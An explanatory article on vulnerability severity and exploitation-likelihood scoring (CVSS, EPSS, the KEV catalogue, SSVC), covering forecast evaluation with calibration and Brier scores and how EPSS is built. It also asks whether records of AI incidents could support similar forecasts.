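# Exploitation-likelihood scoring as a model for forecasting AI incidents

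## What are severity scores, likelihood scores and AI incident records?

In computer security, exploitation-likelihood scoring means estimating, for each publicly known flaw in software or hardware, the probability that attackers will try to use it within a set period. The best-known example is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which dates from 2019.

Organisations began scoring software flaws because they lacked the labour to repair them all. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which found that the median company repaired only 15.5% of its open flaws a month. For years, organisations usually started with the flaws that could do the most damage if attacked. Likelihood scoring adds an estimate of how likely an attack is.

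Researchers have started to collect records of harm from AI systems, much as security teams collect records of attacks. Whether the AI records could be used to make forecasts like those made for software exploitation depends on what each kind of record and score contains.

### Flaws, attacks and scores

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In practice, that means reading data one should not see, altering it, or knocking a system offline. The CVE Program, an international cataloguing effort, gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique identifier, so that a software maker and a hospital's IT department know they mean the same flaw. Each entry is called a CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

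An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Security researchers often write one as a proof of concept to help a vendor fix the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cautions in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that a public proof of concept does not by itself mean anyone has used it in an attack or will. Exploitation activity is the trace that an attack leaves. Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt to use a vulnerability, even if the attempt failed or the targeted machine didn't have the flaw.

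The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes the base score, which is based on properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the machine and how much damage an attack could do. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

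Each day, EPSS uses a statistical model trained on records of past attacks to estimate the probability that sensors will detect exploitation activity against each CVE in the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current model, version 5, in May 2026. EPSS also gives each CVE a percentile, which ranks it against all others and is easy to confuse with the probability. Most CVEs have a very small chance of being attacked in any given month, so a CVE can rank above 90% of the others and still be unlikely to be attacked.

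CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used or tried to use. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has reliable evidence of exploitation and the flaw has a CVE identifier and a clear remedy. US civilian federal agencies must then deal with it by a deadline. The catalogue does not include the probability that a flaw will be exploited in the next month.

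So a single flaw could, without contradiction, have a CVSS score of 9.8, an EPSS score of 0.002 and no entry in the KEV catalogue. An attack using the flaw would be very damaging but is unlikely in the next 30 days, and CISA has not so far listed the flaw as exploited.

The basic record for AI is the incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. For example, if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to scammers who used a cloned voice, the event is a near harm and still counts as an incident. An AI incident database collects such events, each with the news articles, court filings or other reports that document it. The editors of the AI Incident Database record public allegations and do not rule on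 every factual claim. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses a narrower definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces the same disagreement through databases and laws.

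### What makes a forecast checkable

Nobody can score the prediction "Attackers will probably go after this flaw" because it has no deadline, no numerical probability, and no agreed way to tell whether it came true. To make it checkable, a forecaster has to specify these in advance.

The forecast unit is the thing that receives a probability, which for EPSS is one CVE. The units have to come from a list that exists before the outcomes do, because the units to which nothing happens matter as much as the others. If 1,000 flaws each get a forecast of 2% and attackers target 20 of them, showing that the forecast was right requires counting the other 980 too.

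The forecast also needs a time window and a label, the recorded yes-or-no outcome that people use to train and check the forecast. For EPSS, the label is "yes" if at least one data provider logged exploitation activity against the CVE within the 30-day window. An attack that no sensor noticed is labeled "no", so EPSS forecasts what will be recorded, which can differ from what happens. That difference is tolerable when sensors are numerous and steady, but serious when they are few and inconsistent.

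The base rate is the share of all units for which the event happens in the window. A forecaster who knew nothing about a particular flaw would give this number, so forecasting skill is measured against it. A base rate means little without its window and population. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, followed 25,159 vulnerabilities for the first 12 months after publication and found recorded exploitation for 3.7%. The 2023 paper covered all 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022 and reported exploitation for 6.4% at any time in six and a half years. Neither figure corrects the other, because they cover different populations and windows.

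### One hundred flaws

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose an organisation has 100 known flaws, and attackers try to exploit 5 of them in the next 30 days. The unit is one flaw, the window is 30 days, the label is "attacked" or "not attacked", and the base rate is 5%.

Suppose the organisation has time to fix 10 flaws, and that 4 of the 10 it picks turn out to be among the 5 that attackers choose. Three quantities describe how well it picked:

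- **Effort** is the share of all flaws that the rule tells people to fix: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- **Coverage** is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selects: 4 of 5, or 80%. Statisticians call this recall.
- **Efficiency** is the share of selected flaws that attackers go after: 4 of 10, or 40%. Statisticians call this precision.

Efficiency and coverage trade off against each other. Fixing all 100 flaws would raise coverage to 100% but lower efficiency to 5%. Fixing only one of the five flaws that attackers exploit would give an efficiency of 100% and a coverage of 20%. Efficiency times effort always equals coverage times base rate (here 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.80 × 0.05), because both products are the share of all flaws that the rule selects and attackers also exploit. A rule that picks flaws at random therefore has an efficiency equal to the base rate, on average, however many it picks.

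Coverage, efficiency and effort require only a list of flaws to fix, not probabilities, and either a severity score or a likelihood score can produce that list. Probabilities need a different test, called calibration. About 10% of the flaws given a 10% chance of attack should be attacked, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

If a forecaster gives each of the 100 flaws a 5% chance of being attacked, and attackers target exactly 5, the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for deciding what to fix, because it ranks no flaw above any other. An organisation with time for 10 repairs would have to choose them at random, and would fix an average of 0.5 attacked flaws.

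Real forecasts can behave similarly. *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation for northern tropical Africa* (2024) compares several methods of predicting rain, including one based only on past climate records. That climatological forecast has excellent calibration, but its probabilities fall in a very narrow range and it cannot distinguish wet days from dry ones. It lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event later happens.

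A second forecaster gives a 40% chance of attack to each of the 10 flaws in the earlier selection, 4 of which are attacked, and spreads the one remaining expected attack over the other 90 flaws, at about 1.1% each. This sorted forecast is as well calibrated as the flat forecast, since 4 of 10 is 40% and 1 of 90 is about 1.1%. Unlike the flat forecast, it also lets someone with time for 10 repairs work out which flaws to fix.

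The Brier score puts both qualities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to flaw $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if attackers targeted it and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better. Under the flat forecast, each of the 95 flaws that were not attacked contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, and each of the 5 attacked flaws contributes 0.95², or 0.9025. The average is 0.0475, which can also be calculated as the base rate minus its square, a shortcut that works for any forecaster who always gives the base rate (Hoessly, 2025, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). The sorted forecast scores 0.0339, 29% lower than the flat forecast.

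A third forecaster ranks the flaws in the same order as the sorted forecast but overstates every probability, giving 80% to each of the top 10 and 10% to each of the rest.

| Forecast | Top 10 flaws | Other 90 flaws | Calibrated? | Attacked flaws caught by 10 repairs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5% | 5% | Yes | 0.5 on average | 0.0475 |
| Sorted | 40% | 1.1% | Yes | 4 | 0.0339 |
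| Inflated | 80% | 10% | No | 4 | 0.0570 |
| All zero | 0% | 0% | No | 0.5 on average | 0.0500 |

The inflated forecast is as good as the sorted one for picking 10 repairs. But its Brier score is worse than that of the flat forecast, which contains no information about individual flaws. The inflated forecast scores worse because its probabilities imply 17 attacks, and only 5 occurred.

Calibration matters when people use the forecasts in calculations. Jacobs and colleagues point out that calibrated scores let a defender work out the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws on a given machine. If a server has three of the top 10 flaws and the attacks are independent, the sorted forecast puts the chance of at least one attack at 78%, while the inflated forecast puts it at 99%. A manager deciding whether to take the server offline for a day, or an insurer setting a premium,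 needs the correct probability, which can't be worked out from the ranking.

A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy and written out in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), separates the two qualities:

$$BS = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

The last term depends only on the base rate $\bar{y}$, so it is the same for every forecast in the example, at 0.0475. Resolution measures how much the attack rates in the forecaster's groups differ from the base rate. It is zero for the flat forecast, which has only one group, and 0.0136 for both the sorted and inflated forecasts, which divide the flaws into the same groups. Calibration error is zero for the flat and sorted forecasts and 0.0231 for the inflated one, which more than cancels its gain from sorting.

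In the bottom row of the table, someone who declares every flaw perfectly safe scores 0.0500, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, despite being wrong about every attack that occurred. When few units see the event, almost any forecast of small numbers gets a small Brier score. Hoessly lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among the common misconceptions, and the same confusion appears in the EPSS literature, where Jacobs and colleagues describe a score of 0 as "perfectly calibrated". A score of 0 requires a forecaster to have said 0% or 100% every time and never been wrong. If the true risks in the example are 40% and 1.1%, the sorted forecast is the best anyone can make, and its expected score is still 0.0339. A Brier score is therefore useful only alongside the score of the flat forecast on the same cases. Differences in scores between populations with different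 base rates mostly reflect the base rates.

The example is also artificial in that the count of attacks was exactly 5. If each of 100 flaws had an independent 5% chance of being attacked, the monthly count would fall between 1 and 10 about 98% of the time. Five attacks in one month would also be unremarkable if the true rate were 3% or 8%. With only a hundred units and a handful of events, we can detect a wildly wrong forecast but can't confirm a good one. EPSS avoids this problem because its forecasts can be checked against many more events, with almost 8,000 exploited CVEs in December 2022 alone.

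A forecast of AI incidents would face the same tests. Its probabilities would have to be right on average and higher for riskier cases than for safer ones, across enough recorded outcomes that chance is an unlikely explanation. Can records of AI harm support such forecasts? Each forecast would state a probability for a defined system or type of harm over a fixed period, in a form that later records could show to be wrong.

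## Why is severity a poor guide to which flaws are attacked?

A CVSS base score comes from a short questionnaire about the flaw. In version 3, four of the answers describe how hard an attack would be:

- **Attack vector:** whether an attacker can strike from anywhere on the internet, or needs to be on a neighbouring network, logged in to the machine or physically next to it.
- **Attack complexity:** whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.
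- **Privileges required:** whether the attacker first needs an account, and how powerful an account.
- **User interaction:** whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file.

Three more answers rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each as none, low or high. A final answer, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. For a flaw whose damage stays within the component, they are:

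$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

The base score is the sum of the exploitability and impact scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a machine, with no account and no help from a victim, gets about 3.9 for exploitability and about 5.9 for impact, for a base score of 9.8. If the attacker has to get someone at the machine to open a malicious file, exploitability falls to about 1.8 and the base score to 7.8, which still counts as high. Exploitability can add at most about 3.9 points, so the base score mostly reflects damage.

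None of the eight answers covers exploit code, past attacks or how many people use the software, so the score stays the same when someone publishes a working exploit. CVSS's optional temporal metrics (threat metrics in version 4) do cover the availability of exploits, and its environmental metrics cover how much the affected system matters to a particular organisation. But somebody has to keep these up to date, and as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the NVD, distributes only the base metrics at scale.

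### Comparing attacked flaws with similar ones

A severity score that doesn't take attacks into account might still predict them if attackers prefer flaws that are easy to use and do a lot of damage. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested this with the case-control method, which medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Researchers start with people who have a disease, find similar people to compare them with, and look for a risk factor that separates the groups. In this study, exploitation took the place of the disease, and the suspected risk factor was a high CVSS score.

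An earlier version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), describes the set-up in detail. The cases were 1,277 CVEs that the security company Symantec had recorded in real attacks. The comparison flaws came from the NVD (49,599 flaws), Exploit-DB, a public collection of proof-of-concept exploits (8,122), and exploit kits, the ready-made attack tools that criminals sell each other (114). The researchers drew random samples from each source, matched to the attacked flaws by type of impact, and repeated the draw 400 times. They then compared flaws scoring 6 or more with those scoring lower.

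| Source of the flaws | Attacked, score 6 or more | Attacked, score below 6 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Exploit-DB | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% | 61.7 |

In the NVD sample, flaws with a severity score of 6 or more were over three times as likely as lower-scoring flaws to appear in Symantec's records of attacks. But 95% of these higher-scoring flaws did not appear there. The threshold caught 92% of the attacked flaws, mainly because most flaws met it. About three-quarters of the flaws that Symantec never saw in an attack also scored 6 or more. Knowing that criminals were selling an exploit for a flaw was far more informative than knowing its score.

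Matching on impact doesn't seem to hide part of the score's value, even though impact is one of the score's components. Across the whole NVD, without matching, about 3.6% of flaws scoring 6 or more were in Symantec's records, against 1.3% of the rest. That gap is slightly smaller than the one in the matched sample.

Severity predicts attacks poorly partly because exploitability scores hardly vary. The study used version 2 of CVSS, which scores exploitability separately out of 10, and nearly every flaw got between 8 and 10, so this score can't separate attacked flaws from the rest. Impact varied more. About 52% of the attacked flaws allowed a complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 20% of flaws in the NVD. Attackers seem to care about damage, especially when an exploit takes more work to write, but they ignore many damaging flaws.

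Symantec's products mostly see attacks on ordinary users, so the study can't speak for targeted attacks on a particular company or power station.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Flagging too many flaws is a problem because organisations cannot repair them all. In data from Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws a month, and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%.

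The number of known flaws has kept growing. The CVE list gained 25,068 entries in 2022 and 48,185 in 2025, and The Stack reports that 3,984 of the 2025 entries were critical. In February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which publishes both CVSS and EPSS, forecast a median of 59,427 new entries for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). By mid-year FIRST had raised its forecast to about 66,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes the increase mostly to AI tools that search for flaws on their own. The revised forecast was still far too low, as the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

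Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical roughly halved as the total number grew. An organisation that fixes only critical flaws therefore has fewer to fix than the headline total suggests, but it remains exposed to every attack on a lower-scoring flaw. In Allodi and Massacci's data, 52% of the attacked flaws scored below 9.

### The same coverage for less work

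One way to measure how much work a severity rule wastes is to fix the share of attacked flaws that two rules must catch and compare how many repairs each rule requires. Jacobs and colleagues did this for all CVEs published by 1 December 2022, using exploitation activity over the following 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* repeated the comparison with about 239,000 CVEs when that version launched in March 2025.

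| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Coverage divided by effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CVSS 7 or higher | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| December 2022 | EPSS v3 of 0.088 or higher | 7.3% | 82% | 11.2 |
| March 2025 | CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 |
| March 2025 | EPSS v4, threshold set to match | 6% | about 75% | about 12 |

Picking flaws at random would give an average ratio of 1 in the last column. The severity rule does only slightly better.

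In 2022 the severity rule selected about 110,000 flaws and EPSS selected just under 14,000. If a company's open flaws resembled the whole CVE list and it could fix 15.5% of them a month, it would need nearly four months to fix those selected by severity and about two weeks to fix those selected by EPSS, ignoring any new flaws. In the 2025 comparison, about 6% of the flaws selected by severity had exploitation activity within the next 30 days, compared with 47% of those selected by EPSS.

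Both tests favored EPSS, because its developers ran them and judged both rules against the kind of sensor data that EPSS learns to predict. The gap might well be smaller in another record of attacks. But the evidence that severity is a poor guide doesn't depend on these tests, since Allodi and Massacci found the same weakness in Symantec's data years before EPSS existed.

### When the scores disagree

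Severity and likelihood scores often conflict, as they should if they measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the ratings of 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024 under CVSS, EPSS, a decision tree called SSVC, and the Exploitability Index, which combines a neural network's analysis of the flaw's description with the product's history of exploited flaws. Only five flaws made the top 100 in all four systems. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was close to zero for every pair of systems.

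The kappa figures probably overstate the conflict. To compare CVSS with EPSS, for example, the researchers cut each scale into ten equal bands, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 counted as a match only if EPSS gave it a 70% to 80% probability of attack. EPSS gives very few flaws a probability that high. Rank correlation is a fairer test because it measures only whether two systems put flaws in a similar order, and the researchers found a weak to moderate correlation between CVSS and EPSS.

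Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 10% and one a higher probability, and had no score for the other three. Koscinski and colleagues count this against EPSS. But CVSS also gave 7 or more to over half of the 600 flaws, so many of the attacked ones were almost certain to score that high. EPSS gave nearly every flaw a low probability, and 13 attacked flaws are too few to show whether those probabilities were too low.

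A comparison by Hellsten and colleagues suggests that scores built to estimate the likelihood of attack agree better with each other than with CVSS, which measures damage. They reconstructed the network involved in the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid and collected scores for the flaws in its software. One score was IronMiner, a proprietary system from the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose staff wrote part of the paper. Lockheed Martin built IronMiner separately from EPSS and fitted it to predict which flaws are in the KEV catalogue. The two systems ranked flaws similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but both had only moderate correlations with CVSS.

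Severity scores for the same flaw can also differ. Among 113 flaws scored under both versions 2 and 3 of CVSS, the two scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by as much as 5.7. Hellsten and colleagues also cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, in which assessors rated the same flaw differently from one another and sometimes differently from their own earlier ratings.

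### A decision in place of a score

SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, drops the number altogether. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in 2019, and CISA has its own version. An analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

1. Are attackers using it, is there only a public proof of concept, or neither?
2. Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
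3. Could an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

A decision tree assigns one of four labels based on the answers. "Track" and "Track*" both mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also means watching it more closely. "Attend" means repairing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible.

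Unlike a CVSS base score, the label can change when an exploit appears, because the answer to the tree's first question changes. It also depends on how much harm an attack on the organisation would do. When Koscinski and colleagues ran the 13 KEV flaws through the tree assuming high harm, all 13 were "Act". With medium harm, eight were "Act" and five "Attend", and with low harm, eight were "Attend" and five "Track".

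SSVC is useful to someone who has to decide what to do. But it records only whether attacks are already happening and gives no probability that they will start, so nobody can check its calibration. It can also leave large groups of flaws unranked. In the power-grid study, 621 of 659 records got the same label, "Track".

### In defence of severity

CVSS was never meant to forecast attacks. Much of the blame for using it that way lies with rules built around it, including a US government protocol, quoted by Allodi and Massacci, that told organisations to use base scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, calls CVSS a well-designed and useful standard, but argues that an unexploited flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one scored 6.5 that criminals are using in ransomware campaigns.

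Rankings of flaws must also account for impact, because risk depends on both the chance of an attack and the loss if it succeeds. Suppose one flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss and another has a 20% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. Their expected losses are $100,000 and $10,000, so ranking by likelihood alone wrongly puts the second flaw first.

Hellsten and colleagues observe that equipment in power grid substations gets very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to make money from attacking it. A blackout would still be very costly. The 30-day window can also mislead if grid operators leave flaws unpatched for long periods. A 3% chance of attack each month becomes about 31% over a year if it stays constant and the months are independent.

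Severity and exploitation likelihood are hard to combine into one score. One formula that Hellsten and colleagues propose multiplies the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC label and by one plus the EPSS probability. A flaw that attackers are almost certain to use then gets at most twice the priority of an otherwise identical flaw that they will almost certainly ignore. In an expected-loss calculation, the difference could be a factor of hundreds. Hellsten and colleagues call the formula a heuristic that nobody has validated. CVSS scores don't measure loss anyway, so a score of 8 doesn't imply twice the loss of a 4.

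### What changed in 2026

Severity scores became scarcer in 2026. NIST had aimed to analyse every CVE and add its own severity score, but on 15 April NIST (2026) announced that it would stop. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff could not keep up, even though they processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. According to SC Media, NIST now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in software classed as critical. The rest still appear in the NVD, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

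So a rule such as "fix everything at 7 or higher" now relies more on scores from submitters, and it can't sort a flaw that nobody has scored. NIST now uses evidence of exploitation as one criterion for deciding whether to analyse a flaw. The change also affects EPSS, because its model uses CVSS metrics and product details from the NVD. Since version 4, its developers have used the CVE Program's records as a backup.

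Five days before NIST's announcement, the AI company Anthropic published *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), which advised security teams to patch everything in the KEV catalogue first, and then every flaw above an EPSS threshold of their choosing. That same week, Anthropic announced a project to use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws for defensive purposes. Empirical Security maintains EPSS and sells support for it, and its *Anthropic is right about EPSS that still leaves the hard part* unsurprisingly quotes and endorses the patching advice, but warns that it is only a first step.

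Anthropic's advice applies to any open CVE, whether a person or an AI found it. It doesn't help with flaws that an AI tool has found but nobody has published, because EPSS scores only flaws on the public CVE list. Published flaws don't always get a score immediately either. On the day Microsoft released the last batch in Koscinski and colleagues' study, 142 of the 600 flaws had no EPSS score, while all 600 had a severity score from Microsoft.

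## How does EPSS turn records of attacks into a probability?

EPSS's developers look for publicly known properties that distinguish the flaws attackers have recently tried to use from other flaws. They then give every CVE a probability that depends on how many of those properties it shares. The fullest public account is the 2023 paper by Jacobs and colleagues, which describes version 3.

### Recording the attacks

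Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation supplied the attack records for version 3. Together they manage hundreds of thousands of sensors around the world. Some are intrusion detection systems, which check the traffic on a working network for signs of attack. Others are honeypots, decoy machines with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to one is probably looking for something to break into.

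Most of the sensors rely on signatures, which describe what an attempt to use a particular flaw looks like. When traffic matches a signature, the sensor logs the CVE and the date. EPSS merges the logs from all partners into a single yes or no for each CVE on each day, so one attempt in a day counts the same as a million. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the partners recorded 6.4 million "yes" days across 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs.

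That is an average of more than 500 days of activity per attacked flaw, but the activity is rarely steady. FIRST describes exploitation as bursty, often sporadic and sometimes confined to one place. A report without dates that attackers have used a flaw is therefore of limited use for training. The developers need to know which days the attacks happened on to tell whether they came before or after the publication of an exploit, for example.

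A "no" is less reliable than a "yes", because sensors can only detect attacks on flaws that have a signature. CERT/CC (2022), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, pointed out that only about 10% of CVEs had one. The other 90% would get a "no" every day, even if attackers were exploiting them. CERT/CC was writing about version 2, which had fewer data partners than version 3. If the 10% figure still held for version 3, nearly two-thirds of the flaws that sensors could detect had some recorded activity, and the choice of which signatures to write must have strongly affected which attacks were recorded.

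The 2019 paper by Jacobs and colleagues gives an example of how this can mislead a model. Security companies rarely write a separate signature for each cross-site scripting flaw, a common weakness that lets an attacker plant code in a web page. They use one generic signature to detect the whole class, so the sensor doesn't log a CVE. A model trained on these records would wrongly predict that attackers ignore such flaws. The developers therefore removed cross-site scripting and several similar categories from the model's inputs.

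The sensors also sit mostly where company networks meet the internet. They are unlikely to detect an attack on a factory controller or a medical device, and the 2023 paper mentions a flaw in car keyless-entry systems that they would almost certainly miss. They cannot distinguish a criminal from a researcher testing the same exploit. Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for only a small part of the activity, but have no reliable way to estimate it.

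### Describing the flaws

For every CVE, attacked or not, the developers collect features, which are facts that might help predict an attack. Version 3 had 1,477 features.

| Group | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whose software has the flaw |
| Type of weakness | 188 | The flaw's category in a standard list, such as SQL injection |
| Keywords | 147 | Terms in the CVE's description, such as "remote attacker" |
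| References | 17 | How many web pages the CVE entry links to, in total and by type |
| CVSS | 15 | The answers behind the severity score |
| Security tools | 4 | Whether four testing tools can check for the flaw |
| Exploit code | 3 | Whether Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit has an exploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue or on lists from Google Project Zero or Trend Micro |
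| Social media | 3 | Twitter mentions over the past 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

The developers began with 28,724 candidates and dropped the rare ones. Most of those that remain are simple yes-or-no facts.

About 38% of the CVEs were so old that they had only a version 2 severity score, so the developers trained a separate neural network to estimate the individual ratings behind a version 3 score. In tests, it got all of the ratings right 74.9% of the time. The developers did not filter automated accounts out of the Twitter data.

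Features need dates, as attacks do. Suppose attackers start using a flaw in March, and in June somebody adds an exploit for it to Metasploit, a toolkit for simulating attacks. If the data showed only that Metasploit includes the exploit, its inclusion would look like a warning of the March attacks. FIRST says the developers record when each fact became public, so they can reconstruct what anyone could have known about a flaw on a given day.

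### A score that fits in a spreadsheet

The step from features to a probability is easiest to follow in version 1, which Jacobs and colleagues designed so that anyone could run it in a spreadsheet with public information. They fitted a logistic regression to the paper's 25,159 flaws, 921 of which had recorded exploitation. A selection method that penalises complexity cut the features to 16. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

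$$L = -6.18 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the flaw has property $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, except for the number of references, $n$, where $x_j$ is $\ln(n+1)$. The coefficient of property $j$ is $\beta_j$, and $p$ is the probability of recorded exploitation within a year of publication. $L$ is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, so adding to $L$ multiplies the odds.

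The last column of the table shows the scoring for BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop that let an attacker run code on a machine over the network.

| Property | Coefficient | Multiplies the odds by | BlueKeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.18 | | −6.18 |
| Vendor: Microsoft | 2.44 | 11.5 | 2.44 |
| Vendor: IBM | 2.07 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Exploit in a ready-made attack toolkit | 2.00 | 7.4 | 2.00 |
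| Vendor: Adobe | 1.91 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Vendor: HP | 1.62 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Proof-of-concept exploit published | 1.50 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Vendor: Apache | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0 |
| References, ln(n + 1) | 1.01 | about n + 1 | 2.42 |
| Code execution | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Remote | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Denial of service | 0.22 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Web | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Memory corruption | −0.20 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Local | −0.63 | 0.5 | 0 |
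| Vendor: Google | −0.89 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Vendor: Apple | −1.92 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **2.98** |

A flaw with none of these properties and no references has a probability of about 0.2%. BlueKeep had ten references and both kinds of exploit, and its total of 2.98 converts to 95.2%. No other flaw published in the year after the training period scored as high.

The equation also shows how much each property contributed. With the same ten references but no exploit code of either kind, BlueKeep would have scored 37%. Adding only a proof of concept would have raised the score to 73%.

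These figures are correlations and don't show that publishing an exploit causes attacks. The vendor coefficients are especially crude. Jacobs and colleagues attribute IBM's large coefficient to a handful of widely used products, led by WebSphere, but the model gives an obscure IBM program the same boost. Google's coefficient is negative partly because Google publishes a great many CVEs, few of which attackers exploit.

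### From one equation to 65 trees

In version 1, a published proof of concept multiplies the odds of attack by 4.5, whether the flaw is in a web server that anyone can reach or a device that the attacker has to hold. The real effect probably differs between the two. Adding a term for each pair of features would let the model capture such differences, but 1,477 features make over a million pairs.

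Since version 2, EPSS has used gradient-boosted decision trees, which find useful combinations automatically. A decision tree sorts flaws with a series of questions. The first might be whether exploit code is public. If it is, the next question might be whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet. If no exploit code is public, the next question might instead be whether the flaw is more than a year old. Each path ends in a number that raises or lowers the forecast, so the effect of exploit code can vary widely depending on the answers to other questions.

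A single tree predicts poorly, so boosting builds many trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. Version 3 had 65 trees, each up to 20 questions deep. The developers scaled each tree's correction down to 11%, which stops any one tree from fitting chance patterns in the data too closely. They also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but it did slightly worse.

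To save memory, the training data merges consecutive days on which a flaw's features stayed the same. If the features didn't change for 40 days and sensors detected attacks on six of those days, the model gets one row that records 6 attack days out of 40. Neither the 2023 paper nor FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula that turns such counts into a 30-day probability. The choice of formula matters because attacks come in bursts. If a flaw has 12 attack days a year, scattered at random, the chance of at least one in any given month is 63%. If all 12 fall in the same month, the chance for a month picked at random is 8%.

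The trees forecast better than the equation but are much harder to interpret. Jacobs and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a score into contributions from each feature, to find out which features matter most. Public exploit code had the most influence of any group of features, although the group has only three, while most of the 1,096 vendor features hardly mattered. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE entry, possibly because it measures how much attention a flaw has attracted.

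### Keeping the future out of the training data

The developers split their data by date rather than at random, so that the model could not learn from attacks in November and then "predict" attacks in October. To choose settings such as the number of trees, they trained trial models on data up to 31 October 2021 and tested them on attacks in December 2021. They also held back a fifth of the CVEs at a time, because the same CVE appears in the data on many days and a model could otherwise have done well by recognising particular CVEs.

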